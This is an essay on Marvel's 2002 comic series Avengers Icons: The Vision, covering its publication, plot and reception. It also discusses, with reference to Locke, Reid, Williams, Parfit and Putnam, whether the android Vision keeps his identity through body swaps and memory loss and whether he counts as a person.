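# Avengers Icons: The Vision (2002) and whether its android hero is a person

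## What the series is and what happens in it

*Avengers Icons: The Vision* is a four-issue comic-book series that Marvel Comics published in 2002. Geoff Johns wrote it and Ivan Reis drew it. Its hero is the Vision, an android member of the Avengers, one of Marvel's superhero teams. In the story, he loses his memories, searches for the scientist whose inventions led to his creation, and fights the Gremlin, a machine that claims to be his brother.

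The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema created the Vision for *The Avengers* #57, which went on sale in August 1968. In that issue a hostile robot, Ultron, sends an android he has built against the Avengers. Hank Pym, a scientist on the team, had built Ultron, and according to Marvel's *The Vision Family Tree* (2019), Ultron meant the android to go after Pym and his wife, the Wasp. She is the first to see the android, and her horrified description of him as an unearthly vision gives him his name. He soon turns on Ultron, and in the next issue the Avengers accept him as a member.

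Marvel calls the Vision a *synthezoid*, an android that combines robotics with synthetic organs. Marvel Database, a fan-maintained encyclopedia, describes his body as a working replica of a human one, with counterparts for nearly every organ and for blood and tissue. The design goes back to Phineas Horton, the fictional scientist who built the original Human Torch, an android hero of 1939. (The Human Torch of the Fantastic Four is a human who took the name later.) The Vision's mind is based on a *brain pattern*, a recording of a human mind that an inventor can use to give an android a personality. Ultron used the pattern of Simon Williams, a superhuman known as Wonder Man whom the Avengers believed dead. According to a long fan biography of the Vision (Monolith, 2018), Ultron took the recording from Pym's laboratory and made it the framework of the new mind.

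Readers learned all of this gradually. The Vision's history contains several *retcons* (short for "retroactive continuity"), the term comics fans use when a later story revises what earlier stories established. For instance, Horton had no acknowledged part in that history until 1975, and Johns's series adds more to it.

These revisions raise two philosophical questions about the character. *Personal identity* concerns what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another. *Personhood* is the status of counting morally, as opposed to being a thing that somebody owns or uses. One can answer either question and leave the other open. A driver may wonder whether a car with a new engine is still the same car without supposing that the car is a person. A woman who loses her memory in an accident remains a person on almost any view, even if her family wonders how much of the woman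 they knew is left.

### Publication

According to Marvel's listing, *Avengers Icons* (2002), the first issue went on sale on August 14, 2002. The second followed on September 11, the third on October 9, and the last on November 13. The covers carry later dates, October 2002 to January 2003, as was usual for American comics. Each issue cost $2.99. The digital editions run to 21 or 23 pages each and 88 in all, about the length of a thin graphic novel.

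"Icons" was a label for solo stories about characters who usually appeared in team books. Earth's Mightiest Blog lists the Thing, Nightcrawler and Tigra as other examples and distinguishes the label from Icon, a Marvel imprint for creator-owned work. MyComicShop's retail guide, *Vision (2002 Marvel) comic books*, lists the series as the second *Avengers Icons* title, after a *Tigra* series earlier in 2002. It was also the Vision's second limited series under his own name, after one in 1994.

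Johns was fairly new to comics. He was building a reputation with *Flash* and *JSA* at the rival publisher DC, and was just taking over Marvel's main *Avengers* title from Kurt Busiek. Matt C (2009), who reviewed the series for the Paradox Comics Group blog, remembered its first issue coming out slightly before Johns's first *Avengers*. He was also "pretty sure" that Johns and Reis had never worked together before. Johns and Reis went on to much larger projects, including DC's *Blackest Night* in 2009. MyComicShop places the events of the series after *Avengers* #60 in that title's third run, so Marvel meant it to be part of the Vision's continuing history, and readers could expect its consequences to last.

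Joe Pimentel inked Reis's pencils, with help from Oclair Albert on the last issue, and Brian Haberlin made the covers on a computer. CLZ's *Father of the Machine* (2002), a catalogue record for the third issue, also lists Chris Sotomayor as colourist, Paul Tutrone as letterer, and Tom Brevoort, Andy Schmidt and Marc Sumerak as editors.

Marvel collected the four issues in 2005 as *Vision: Yesterday and Tomorrow*, a paperback that also reprints the Vision's 1968 debut. A second edition followed in 2015, the year the character first appeared in a film, *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Bedetheque's *Avengers Icons* (2015) dates that edition to May 6 and gives it 120 pages. The Slings and Arrows' review, *The Vision*, credits the film with prompting the reissue and notes that Marvel later included the series in a larger collection of Johns's *Avengers* work.

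### The four issues

The first issue, "Yesterday and Tomorrow", begins at the New York World's Fair of 1939, where Professor Horton presents a prototype android with artificial intelligence. During the exhibition a German spy steals the android's solar gem, and nobody knows what the Third Reich did with it. The Vision wears a solar gem too. According to Marvel's *Vision*, the publisher's page on the character, the jewel on his forehead collects sunlight to power him and can fire beams of heat. The prototype is nicknamed "the vision of tomorrow", which gives the hero's name a second origin, decades before the Wasp's fright.

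The story then moves to the present, when a boy named Derek Hoffman has just moved to Queens, the part of New York where the fair took place. His father, Steve, is in the military, and Atomic Avenue's *Avengers Icons*, a notice on a site for buying and selling comics, describes Derek as sick of moving around the country. He goes to explore the derelict fairgrounds at night with his camera and runs into the Vision, who plainly has something wrong with him. According to The Slings and Arrows, the reader cannot be sure throughout the first issue whether this is the Vision or only someone who looks like him.

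The second issue, "Eye of the Beholder", explains that someone or something has downloaded and stolen the Vision's memory, and that a strange electronic creature called the Gremlin is attacking him. According to MyComicShop, this part of the story takes place in a cemetery near the old fairgrounds. Horton's grave has drawn the Vision there. He wants to talk to the professor, but Horton is dead, so Derek helps him trace Horton's granddaughter, Victoria Anderson, a student at Penn State University.

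It is unclear how much the Vision has forgotten. The publisher's blurb, which appears in Hoopla's *Vision* (2020), the entry for a digital edition, describes him as "partially amnesiac". That fits the plot, since a hero with no memories would not know to look for Horton. Some retellings attribute the memory loss to a malfunction, while Marvel attributes it to an attack by the Gremlin. The attack is more likely, because the blurb and MyComicShop both describe a theft, which implies a thief rather than a malfunction.

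In the third issue, "Father of the Machine", the Vision and Derek reach the campus in State College and find Victoria at a wild house party. She has not followed her grandfather into science and, according to the blurb, is reluctant to help, but she is wearing a solar gem on a necklace. Horton appears as a hologram, and Marvel writes that the Vision gets "valuable information on the Gremlins from his creator", though every other account has only one Gremlin. The Gremlin also arrives on campus, intent on seizing the Vision's body and ready to kill anyone in its way.

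In the last issue, "Dogfight", the Gremlin has gained control of a B-52 bomber with a full load of bombs and means to crash it into Philadelphia. The Vision, Victoria, Derek and Derek's father try to stop it. The Slings and Arrows reviewer thought the solution and its source were the neatest part of the plot, but didn't reveal them. Marvel's character page lists the Gremlin as destroyed.

The Vision gets his memory back, but from then on his mechanical skeleton shows whenever he makes his body intangible. Victoria then tells him that they are family, and he is grateful. Marvel's page on the Vision lists her among his relatives as an "informal adoptive niece".

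### Where the Gremlin comes from

In the slang of Second World War airmen, a gremlin was an imaginary creature that sabotaged aircraft, and the name suits a machine that specialises in taking over other machines. Three sources give conflicting accounts of the machine's origin. In the publisher's blurb, it is a "technological terror" that the Nazis programmed during the war, using technology stolen from Horton, to spread fear and death from the skies. Matt C calls it another synthezoid of Horton's own creation. On Marvel's character page, it is an offshoot of Horton's early work that learned to use the solar gem "as an agent of the Russians".

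The blurb has the best support. It matches the opening of the series, in which a German spy robs Horton in 1939. It also matches the list of the Vision's relatives elsewhere on the same Marvel page, which describes the Gremlin as a self-proclaimed brother "created via stolen Horton technology". Matt C summed up the plot in half a sentence and probably shortened "from Horton's technology" to "by Horton".

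It is less clear why the character page mentions Russians. Marvel has another villain with the same name, a Soviet mutant whose real name is Kondrati Topolov and who first appeared in *The Incredible Hulk* #163 in 1973. Whoever wrote the page may have confused the two. Both accounts could also be true if the Soviets took the machine from the Germans after the war. But neither the blurb nor MyComicShop's synopses mention any Russians, so a mix-up seems more likely.

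The difference affects the Gremlin's claim to be the Vision's "brother". If Horton had built both machines, the claim would rest on their having the same maker, as siblings share a father. According to the blurb, Horton never intended the Gremlin to exist. It shares a technology with the Vision, and each of them began as someone's weapon, though the plot summaries don't note this similarity.

### Reception

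Matt C bought the series partly because of favourable reviews he remembers from 2002. In 2009 he wrote that he had fond memories of it, but on rereading he found the story "a little too clichéd" and the ending "overly sentimental". He doesn't describe the ending, but he probably means Victoria's welcome. He still admired the art for its clean lines and exciting page layouts. He particularly remembered the World's Fair sequence, and partly credited Sotomayor's muted colours for its period feel.

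The Slings and Arrows reviewer reached much the same conclusion for more specific reasons. Comics had already used the plot of a machine-controlling intelligence linked to the hero's creation, and in this reviewer's opinion the story "never really catches fire". Derek serves mainly to ask the questions a reader would ask. His bulky computer and messaging software, current in 2002, have dated badly. This reviewer also thought better of Reis's work, praising his detailed pages and the disturbing new look he gave the Vision's body, and noticed that Reis had signed his name on a tombstone.

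These are fair complaints about the Gremlin, but they apply less to the other half of the story, in which a machine without a past looks for relatives. Atomic Avenue praised that half, crediting Johns with a knack for finding "the character element around which he can build a story" and calling this one a tale of "a machine who is more human than he knows". The site is in the business of selling back issues, so its praise carries somewhat less weight. Its review also covers only the set-up (the World's Fair and the unhappy boy in Queens), not how Johns resolves it.

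The Slings and Arrows describes Derek as a device for exposition, while Atomic Avenue treats his life as half of the subject. The structure of the series gives the second reading some support. MyComicShop lists Steve Hoffman only as a cameo in each of the first three issues, but in the fourth he and his son face the bomber, which suggests that Johns was bringing together a second family as well as the Vision's.

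## What makes the Vision the same individual: body, brain pattern or memory

When the Vision loses his memories in the 2002 series, he looks for Horton, the man who built his body. That body is one thing that might make him the same individual from year to year. The others are his mind, which began as a recording of Simon Williams's, and the memories he has gathered since 1968, which belong to neither Williams nor Horton. Marvel's writers have removed or replaced each of these at some point, so his history can be used to test how much each one matters to his identity.

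### The body

In 1968 Roy Thomas thought of the Vision's body as entirely Ultron's work, with no earlier history. Borenstein, in *Re: Vision*, identifies two later hints that it was older, the Vision's unexplained claustrophobia and an enemy robot's remark that he was of "three decades' vintage". Steve Englehart, who eventually wrote the explanation, told the fan blog Unearthly Visions (2016) that the idea came from the artist Neal Adams or from Thomas, and that people at Marvel already knew it well.

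In *Avengers* #134 and #135 (1975), the Vision learns his origin when a time traveller called Immortus sends him into his own past. Ultron had taken the inert body of the original Human Torch and made the aged Horton help rebuild it, but Horton deliberately left the Torch's memories in place. The android woke, fought Ultron and lost, and Horton died of his injuries. Ultron then erased the memories and installed Simon's brain pattern. The Vision is delighted that he "did not spring full-blown from Ultron's brow" and had once been a great hero.

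The Vision doesn't remember being the Torch, though, and he has a different personality. Borenstein compares him to an adoptee who learns as an adult who their biological parents were. The comparison explains why the news matters to him, but an adoptee who traces their birth parents gains relatives and a history without turning out to be one of those parents. In the same way, the Vision gains an ancestry. He can take credit for the Torch's deeds in the war only if having the same body is enough to make him the same individual.

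John Byrne then removed the ancestry in his 1989 stories for *West Coast Avengers*. An old man who appears to be Horton looks at the Vision's parts and says they are not his work. Soon afterwards the Torch wakes up and the two androids meet. If the Torch had been lying inert all along, Ultron could not have turned him into the Vision.

That left the Vision's claustrophobia without a cause. Kurt Busiek, who wrote *Avengers Forever* about ten years later, told Unearthly Visions he thought the Torch's buried memories were essential to the Vision, asking "if he was never the Torch, why would he have that?" He therefore had Immortus use the Forever Crystal, a device for altering time, to make both stories true. He admitted it was "not the most elegant of solutions", but any other he could think of would have cancelled either the Vision's history or the Torch's return.

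Accounts differ on what the crystal did. Marvel writes that Immortus created a duplicate Torch, which fell into Ultron's hands. In Monolith's biography, Immortus splits the Torch's timeline at the moment Ultron arrives and keeps both results in one world, which makes the two bodies "equally original". If Marvel is right, the Vision's body is a copy that never fought in any war. If Monolith is right, the Vision's body has as good a claim to the Torch's past as the Torch's own. Even then, the Vision can't be the Torch, because the android who stayed behind would also be the Torch, and they are two separate androids. Philosophers usually raise this problem about copied minds, but here it applies to bodies.

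Johns's series gives the Torch a predecessor, a World's Fair prototype that, according to The Slings and Arrows, worked less well than Horton had planned. In this account the Vision's name comes from a memory of that machine, which is odd because Ultron had erased the android's old memories. Like the claustrophobia, the memory suggests that something from Horton's time survived. But only a name and a design come from the prototype, and none of the accounts suggests that its parts ended up in the Vision.

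A 1993 story is the strongest evidence against the idea that the Vision's body makes him the same individual. In *Avengers* #360, the Anti-Vision, an evil Vision from a parallel Earth, swaps bodies with the hero to infiltrate the team. Nick Peron notes in *Vision #4*, an annotated issue summary on his website, that this left the hero stuck in the other android's body. According to Marvel Database, the body the Anti-Vision had taken was a wreck by 1994. If so, the Vision who visits Horton's grave in 2002 has a body that this world's Horton never worked on. The writers still treat him as the hero and the villain in his old body as an impostor.

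The Vision's body has also been repaired many times. Marvel's *Didja Know... The Origin of the Vision* (2018) lists several occasions when someone wrecked it and someone else rebuilt it, including a period when he could appear only as a hologram.

### The brain pattern

Iron Man and Hank Pym recorded Simon Williams's mind as he lay dying because, Peron explains, they hoped to somehow revive him. The plan assumed that a man survives wherever his brain pattern runs. Years after Ultron used the recording for his own purposes, Simon turned out to be alive and accused the Vision of stealing his mind.

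In Peron's summary of *Avengers #160*, Simon's criminal brother, the Grim Reaper, put the Vision and Simon on mock trial over this problem, appointed the Black Panther for the defence, and planned to let one of them live and kill the other. In 1985, according to the synopsis *Vision and the Scarlet Witch (2nd series) #2*, he meant to transfer the memories the Vision and Simon shared into a zombie replica of Simon, as though what they shared were the real Simon.

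The Vision's own worry is closer to everyday life. It reaches a crisis in "Showdown", issue 23 of the third *Avengers* series, which VCU Libraries Gallery's *Avengers* record dates to December 1999 and credits to Busiek and the artist George Pérez. By then Simon is in a relationship with the Vision's ex-wife, Wanda Maximoff, the Scarlet Witch, an Avenger with magical powers. When Simon presses the Vision to admit that he resents the relationship, the Vision hits him.

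The Vision says he accepts the relationship but, as Unearthly Visions recounts, he is distressed that he and Simon also share a love of jazz, chess and satirical literature. He had taken his love for Wanda as proof that he was somebody in his own right. Now he suspects he only does what Simon would have done in his place.

Simon replies that he is the jealous one. The Vision began as a copy of him but has had experiences that Simon never had, and he is free of Simon's mistakes. Even Ultron had recently found that the Vision's brain pattern had become unique. Busiek told Unearthly Visions that the Vision is the bookish boy Simon used to be, without the memories of an abusive father or of his own failures. The Vision doesn't accept this right away but flies off to think, and Peron notes that he left the team over it.

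Simon reaches the right conclusion, but his argument is weaker than it needs to be. It shows that he and the Vision now differ in character, but two things can be exactly alike and still be two. Two new copies of a novel contain the same words, and if someone spills coffee on one, the other stays clean. Philosophers call this kind of likeness *qualitative identity*, and they call being one and the same thing *numerical identity*. The Vision was never numerically identical to Simon, even in the first second after Ultron switched him on, when he had done nothing of his own. One of them was walking about in New York while the other lay in a coma. Even if they had shared every taste for the rest of their lives, they would still have been two individuals, as twins are.

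Another, gentler story from the 1990s also illustrates that an android could behave exactly like a dead man without bringing him back to life. In 1991 a scientist named Miles Lipton repaired a fault in the Vision's software by installing the recorded mind of his murdered son, Alex. According to Marvel Database's summary of "Familial Connections", Alex's widow later asks the Vision to visit the dying Lipton and run a program that will make the android behave like Alex. The program apparently fails, but the Vision still makes Lipton's last few hours happy because he cares about him.

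The brain pattern also cannot explain how the Vision remains the same individual over time. He ran on Simon's pattern until 1989, had none until 1991, then ran on Alex's until 1994 and on a blend of the two after that. If the pattern determined which individual he was, each change would have replaced him with a different one.

### Memory

The classic case for memory comes from John Locke, in a chapter that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. His argument runs roughly as follows:

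1. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as "the same thinking thing, in different times and places".
2. It does this through consciousness, which reaches the past by way of memory.
3. Therefore, someone now is the same person as someone in the past exactly when the present one can remember the past one's thoughts and actions from the inside.

Locke imagined the consciousness of a prince, with all its memories, passing into the body of a cobbler. He thought the result would be the same man as the cobbler but the same person as the prince. The 1993 body swap is nearly the same story, and Marvel's writers came to the same conclusion as Locke.

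The theft of 2002 is harder to judge. Locke held that someone who has permanently lost the memory of part of his past is the same man, but not the same person who did the things he has forgotten. The Vision's memories are retrievable, since he gets them back. But they are no longer in his head, unlike a human patient's buried memories, which might still be there, so for most of the story he has no way to recall them. Applied strictly, Locke's test makes the android in the cemetery the same person as the old Vision only for the parts of his life that he still remembers.

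Thomas Reid showed in 1785 that Locke's memory test also leads to a contradiction. He described a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but by the time he is a general he has forgotten it and still remembers capturing the flag. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, who is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy, which is impossible. The same problem arises if the Vision in the cemetery remembers last year's battles but has forgotten his first day as an Avenger in 1968, which he still remembered last year. He would be the same individual as last year's Vision, who was the same individual as the 1968 newcomer, but he would not be the same individual as that newcomer.

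Locke's followers usually repair his memory test by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, in which a person at each stage of life remembers something of the stage before. On this version, the Vision is still the same individual if his amnesia is only partial and he has kept even one memory from before it, but a complete erasure would break the chain.

Bernard Williams doubted that even a complete erasure of memory would matter. In "The Self and the Future" (1970) he asked readers to imagine learning that someone will torture them tomorrow, and then learning that the torturer will wipe their memories first. Most people would find no comfort in the second announcement. By the same reasoning, the Vision could have dreaded the Gremlin's next attack even if he had known he would face it without his memories.

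Merely storing the downloaded memories would not turn the Gremlin into the Vision, just as stealing a diary does not make the thief its author. But if a machine ran the stolen memories and seemed to recall, from the inside, marrying Wanda, that machine would have to count as the Vision under the repaired test.

Williams also objected to this. In "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1957) he imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. If that can happen to Charles, it can happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, because then they would be the same person, and there is no reason to prefer one of them. Williams concluded that neither is Fawkes, and that Charles would not be Fawkes even if Robert had no such memories. He thought identity required the same body, because memories, unlike an individual, can be copied any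 number of times. The two Torches of *Avengers Forever* are a problem for that view.

Marvel later published a story close to Williams's case. After the Vision was destroyed in 2004, his memories went into a suit of armour that a young time traveller had left behind, and the armour came to life as a teenage Vision called Jonas. Marvel Database describes Jonas as "a new, unique entity". Iron Man later rebuilt the original Vision. If having the Vision's memories were enough to be him, he would already have been back as Jonas.

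In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a patient's brain into a different body. Both people wake up with the patient's memories and character. Parfit accepted that the patient is identical to neither of them, but he argued that the division can hardly count as death, because each is related to the patient just as a sole survivor would have been. He concluded that what matters in survival is *psychological continuity*, not identity. This continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link one stage of a life to the next, and it comes in degrees.

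I find this the most useful way to compare the two machines of 2002. A Gremlin that had acquired all of the Vision's memories but still wanted to bomb Philadelphia would be continuing very little of the Vision's life. The amnesiac Vision continues rather more of it because he wants to talk to Horton.

### Memories without feelings

Byrne's "Vision Quest" (*West Coast Avengers* #42 to #45, 1989) is the earlier story that most resembles the theft in the 2002 series. The Vision once took control of the world's computers, and several governments fear what he might have learned from them. Their agents abduct him, take him apart and wipe his mind. They also have every trace of him, including his backup, removed from the Avengers' computers.

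Pym puts the Vision back together. According to the retailer Neighborhood Comics, Pym restores the Vision's memories but can't restore his emotional attachment to them without Simon's brain pattern, which Simon refuses to provide. He objects that nobody asked his permission the first time. Peron, in *West Coast Avengers*, vol. 2 #45, adds that Simon is also in love with Wanda, a motive he admits only later.

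On Locke's test, the rebuilt Vision should be the same person if he remembers his old life. But in the synopsis *Avengers West Coast #47*, Pym has reprogrammed him with "all the lost knowledge", which may not amount to memory. With the backup gone, Pym presumably had to piece that knowledge together from other records. A woman with total amnesia could learn her own biography by heart and still not remember living any of it. If the Vision was in her position, he failed Locke's test, however much his memory banks contained.

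When Simon relents and offers his brain pattern, the Vision declines. He says that he is now a different entity, and that a new copy of the pattern would only produce something programmed to imitate the earlier Vision, not bring him back. He and Wanda later annul their marriage because he thinks it wrong to take a dead predecessor's place.

This objection is sound against the pattern alone, since Simon's recording contained nothing of the Vision's years with Wanda. It is less convincing against the pattern and the memories together. The earlier Vision had also started from a copy of Simon, and his feelings were still his own. If one source restored his capacity for feeling and another restored his past, it is hard to say what else would be missing. One possible answer is the right history, because the old feelings grew out of his life, while Pym would have assembled the new ones. Parfit would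 not have been troubled by this difference, since he accepted continuity with any cause.

The Vision's first solo series, by Bob Harras and Manny Clark, reversed most of the damage in 1994. In the story, Ultron turns out to have built in a backup of Simon's brain pattern, which begins to clash with Alex Lipton's. In the last issue, according to Peron, the Anti-Vision tries to take back his original body by trapping the Vision in a dream. Simon and Alex appear there as parts of the Vision's personality and warn him that he is needed in the waking world. He wakes with his emotions restored and takes leave from the team to work out who he is going to be.

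For some years afterwards, the Vision told Wanda that he was not the man she had married. He had believed this in 1989, but now he was lying to spare her further pain. He had recovered the feelings that went with his old memories, including his love for her. The writers had come to treat the missing years as an interruption in one life, even though he had sincerely believed at the time that he was somebody new.

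### The ending of 2002

I read Johns's ending as favouring the repaired version of the memory view, in which a chain of memories can survive a gap. The Vision regains his past while his body changes permanently, and he continues as the same Avenger, now with a visible skeleton. Marvel's blurb for the collection fits this reading. In it, the danger is that the Gremlin will "reprogram and erase the Vision's very humanity", which could happen even if his body stayed intact.

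According to the summaries, the Vision recovers his memories, but it isn't clear from them whether he gets the originals back from the Gremlin or receives a copy, which is the difference that Williams and Parfit argued about. The summaries also don't include anything he says about who he was in the meantime. Derek and Victoria help him while most of his past is missing, and Victoria, who never knew an earlier Vision, calls him family because of what her grandfather made.

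## Whether the Vision is a person: emotion, the machine body and acceptance by others

Victoria Anderson refers to the Vision as family, which implies that he is a person, since people seldom think of equipment that way. Marvel's writers have disagreed for decades about whether he is one. They usually ask whether he is human, which is a different question and easy to answer. The Vision isn't human, but neither is Thor, an immortal from Asgard whom the Avengers treat as a person.

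### Emotion

The best-known evidence that the Vision has feelings comes from *Avengers* #58 (1968). When the team lets him join, he asks whether they accept him even though he is not truly human. Cadre, in *The Vision and the Scarlet Witch*, quotes Hank Pym's reply that the first Avengers included an Asgardian and a "green-skinned, tormented behemoth", the Hulk, and that the team asks only for "a man's worth". The Vision excuses himself and weeps in the next room. The comics scholar Peppard (2020), in *(Behold?) The Vision’s Penis*, notes that the famous caption about an android being able to cry is Pym's remark to the other Avengers, who know what the Vision is doing but give him privacy.

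The Vision is probably not pretending, because someone who fakes tears to win sympathy needs an audience, and he already had what he wanted. But he could still be a machine that feels nothing and produces tears when it registers acceptance. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people usually assume that others feel as they do because they have similar bodies and brains. That reasoning is weaker for an android.

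In a comic, though, the writer decides what is true, and readers conventionally trust a character's thought balloons. Pym's caption is weaker evidence, since he is guessing from another room. The Vision used to speak in rectangular balloons, and Cadre recalls that they became round after he freed himself from a control crystal Ultron had built into his brain. Readers can infer from the change how he sounds, but not whether he feels anything. The television series *WandaVision* offers more direct evidence. According to *WandaVision Gets to the Heart of Things in Previously On* (2021), Wanda visits the Vision's dead body and cannot feel his mind, which implies that he once had a mind she could feel.

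Roy Thomas meant the Vision's feelings to be real. 50 Year Old Comics' *Avengers #58 (November, 1968)* points out that he has more than once named the Adam Link stories as an influence. Otto Binder published the first of them, "I, Robot", in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939, and its robot hero wants to live as an ordinary human being and have others treat him as one. Cadre observes that Thomas's android had stronger feelings than anyone else. He spent his nights reading poetry and listening to jazz, snapped at his friends and then apologised, and despaired because he thought he couldn't really feel.

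The Vision was a poor judge of his own emotions. In *Avengers* #105 (1972), he is unmoved by a seductress called Lorelei and concludes that only humans can love, though the encounter shows only that he doesn't love her. Steve Englehart had him marry Wanda in 1975. According to *Illustrated Man 10 The Vision* (2017), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, love, marriage and parenthood legitimated his claim to humanity. The wedding shows that Wanda believed in his feelings, though she could have been mistaken.

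John Byrne thought it was a mistake to give an android emotions and a family, and in 1989 he took both away. Cadre calls this a wild misreading of a character who had always been the most emotional member of the team. The change is a good test of whether a person needs emotions, because the rebuilt Vision could still reason. He refused Simon Williams's brain pattern and explained why. Marvel Fandom's *Vision Vol 2 7* summarises a later retelling of the period, in which Wanda weeps that he used to be kind and he answers that the truth is kind.

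This cold Vision fits Locke's definition of a person, as a self-aware thinking being, as well as the loving husband did. By that definition he was a person throughout, but if personhood requires emotion, he stopped being a person in 1989 and had to become one again. Locke's definition gives the more plausible result here, since few people would say that anyone was free to scrap him in the meantime. The difficulty with it is that if nothing could please or hurt him, it is hard to say how scrapping him would harm him.

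### The machine body

A forum thread by codystarbuck (2024) quotes Thomas as saying that he had pictured the inside of the Vision as "more organic, with synthetic flesh and blood and bone". The artist Neal Adams drew machinery instead in *Avengers* #93 (1971), where Pym shrinks to the size of an insect and travels through the Vision's body. Thomas had given Adams a nearly free hand and didn't want to quibble.

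In 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a similar journey into a thinking, feeling machine, enlarged until a visitor could walk in as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. Leibniz concluded that perception cannot arise from machinery. But a visitor to an enlarged human brain would see only cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals. Leibniz believed in immaterial souls, so he could accept that brains don't perceive either. Anyone who thinks brains produce feelings can't use his argument against the Vision.

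Cadre quotes the Vision's own argument. Some men have artificial arms, legs or eyes, the Vision says, and "I have prosthetic everything!" Having one or two artificial arms plainly doesn't make anyone less of a person. The brain is a harder case, because the dispute is about whether an artificial brain can do what a natural one does.

Byrne's drawing of the dismantled Vision probably did more than any argument to turn readers against him. It shows him as a collection of robot parts, with a skin like an empty costume. The journalist Karen Walker wrote in *Back Issue* in 2010 that nothing before or since had done as much to shape how people see him, and that after seeing it readers found it hard to "think of Vision as a synthetic man, not a machine". But she is describing the picture's effect, and a drawing of a dissected human would also make it hard to think of the subject as somebody's husband.

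Ivan Reis also showed the machinery. When his Vision becomes intangible, the outer layer turns transparent and, according to The Slings and Arrows, exposes tubes and gears resembling human innards. Unlike Byrne's Vision, who lies in pieces after other people have taken him apart, Reis's is whole and can still act. The change is also permanent by the time Victoria welcomes him into her family. Geoff Johns could have restored the old body along with the memories, but he didn't. This suggests that he saw no conflict between the Vision's visibly mechanical body and his acceptance into the family, though Johns is not known to have said so.

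Another objection is that the Vision can be copied. Unearthly Visions quotes an unnamed author "who has a history of writing the Vision" and who asks whether something "so easily copied and retrieved" can have the same intrinsic value as a human being. The author also asks whether any of the human Avengers should ever risk their lives for him, and says no, because "He is a toaster". The author is very probably Byrne, since Cadre remembers him repeatedly calling the Vision a toaster in interviews.

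The author confuses how much danger the Vision is in with how much he matters. If he has a backup, his friends do have less reason to die for him, but only because he is in less danger, just as a firefighter has less reason to run into a burning house for someone in a fireproof suit. A backup wouldn't undo any pain he had felt. And if Bernard Williams was right that a copy of someone's memories is not that person, restoring the backup would produce a replacement and leave the original Vision dead.

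In Byrne's own story, the Vision's friends couldn't retrieve his old personality. (Cadre reports that Byrne later said another copy existed on Saturn's moon Titan, but no writer ever used it.) Byrne was more sympathetic to the X-Men heroine Phoenix, who kills herself and later turns out to have been a duplicate of the real woman. In a 1998 comment in Byrne Robotics' *Frequently Asked Questions Archive*, he said he thought this made the story more moving, because it meant that "even a COPY will make the ultimate sacrifice".

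### Conduct

The Gremlin and the Vision share technology, but the Gremlin is still trying to bomb a city nearly sixty years after the war, while the Vision turned against his maker almost at once. But in his own account in #58, which 50 Year Old Comics retells, the Vision briefly tried to resist Ultron's order to kill the Avengers and then gave in. He changed sides only after meeting them.

The Vision and the Gremlin differ in design, so their behavior doesn't necessarily show that the Vision made a choice while the Gremlin merely followed its program. Peppard attributes the Vision's ability to resist Ultron to Simon's brain pattern, and the Gremlin has no human pattern in any of the summaries. If Ultron installed a conscience by accident, the Vision's rebellion and the Gremlin's obedience came equally from how each was built.

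The same is true of people, who don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Many philosophers still hold that people can act freely if they respond to reasons and would have acted differently had the reasons been different, a position called *compatibilism*. The Vision's change of sides fits this position well, because he changed his mind after learning what the Avengers were like.

One of the Vision's later acts was compelled. Ultron had hidden a command, the Ultron Imperative, in all his robotic creations, which drove them to rebuild him if he was destroyed. According to Monolith, it made the Vision steal a block of adamantium, a nearly indestructible metal, and he could not control himself, so no argument could have stopped him. The contrast between this theft and his earlier act is better evidence of choice than the comparison with the Gremlin, because the same android, with the same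 brain pattern, acted for reasons on one occasion and under compulsion on the other.

In the 2013 series *Avengers A.I.*, according to Unearthly Visions, the Vision sensed that Ultron's hidden commands were about to take effect and rebuilt his entire body to override them. This precaution is much like that of a recovering alcoholic who pours away every bottle in the house.

None of this proves that the Gremlin is not a person. A soldier who obeys an order to bomb a city is still a person, and may be guilty. If the Gremlin really wants things, such as the Vision's body, its loyalty to a terrible mission makes it dangerous but does not count against its being a person. The summaries contain too little about its inner life to settle whether it is one.

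### Acceptance

Unlike Victoria, the Gremlin had nobody to confirm its claim to be family. Marvel lists Simon Williams and the original Human Torch each as an "informal adoptive brother" of the Vision, but the Gremlin is a brother only by its own account. Acceptance might also decide who is a person, if personhood is like citizenship, which a community grants or withholds. Or personhood might be a fact about someone, which a community can get right or wrong.

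The philosopher Hilary Putnam took something close to the first view in "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964). He argued that no discovery could settle whether a sufficiently humanlike robot was conscious, so people would have to decide. He favoured counting such a robot as conscious, because he thought discriminating against it for its hard parts would be as silly as discriminating against a human for their skin colour.

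Marvel's writers made the same comparison, but the public in their stories often reached the opposite conclusion. Monolith mentions pickets against "inhuman creatures" on the team. Cadre describes a man in the street who shakes his fist at androids trying to take over from "real people", and a badly spelled letter telling Wanda that androids have no souls. Her brother also forbade her to love "that thing".

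Arsonists later burned down the couple's house in Leonia, New Jersey. Cadre had remembered this as an attack on a mixed marriage, but on rereading the story he found that the arsonists hated each of them separately, merely for existing. In a follow-up by Englehart, their chief complaint is about Wanda, who is a *mutant* (Marvel's term for a human born with unusual powers). The fire is therefore poor evidence about attitudes toward androids in particular.

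If acceptance made the Vision a person, he would be a person inside Avengers Mansion but not on the street outside. The arsonists would have wronged Wanda but not him. He could also lose his personhood in a quarrel. In the issue that Marvel Fandom summarises, the Vision and Wanda laugh together at his joke about a talking toaster. Later, when he confronts her with the fact that their children aren't real, she calls him a toaster and says that he isn't real either. He is the same android in both scenes, so it makes more sense to say that Wanda was wrong about him when she was angry than that he had stopped being a person.

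Acceptance can create kinship without creating personhood. Adoptive parents make a child part of their family, but the child was already a person. Victoria's welcome can likewise make the Vision her relative while recognising him as someone who can be one. Her words alone don't prove that she is right about him, since people also call their dogs family. Her grandfather's work can't be her whole reason for welcoming him, because it would apply to the Gremlin too. She may also have been going by how the Vision had behaved, although the summaries don't give her reasons.

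### Death in 2004 and a family of his own

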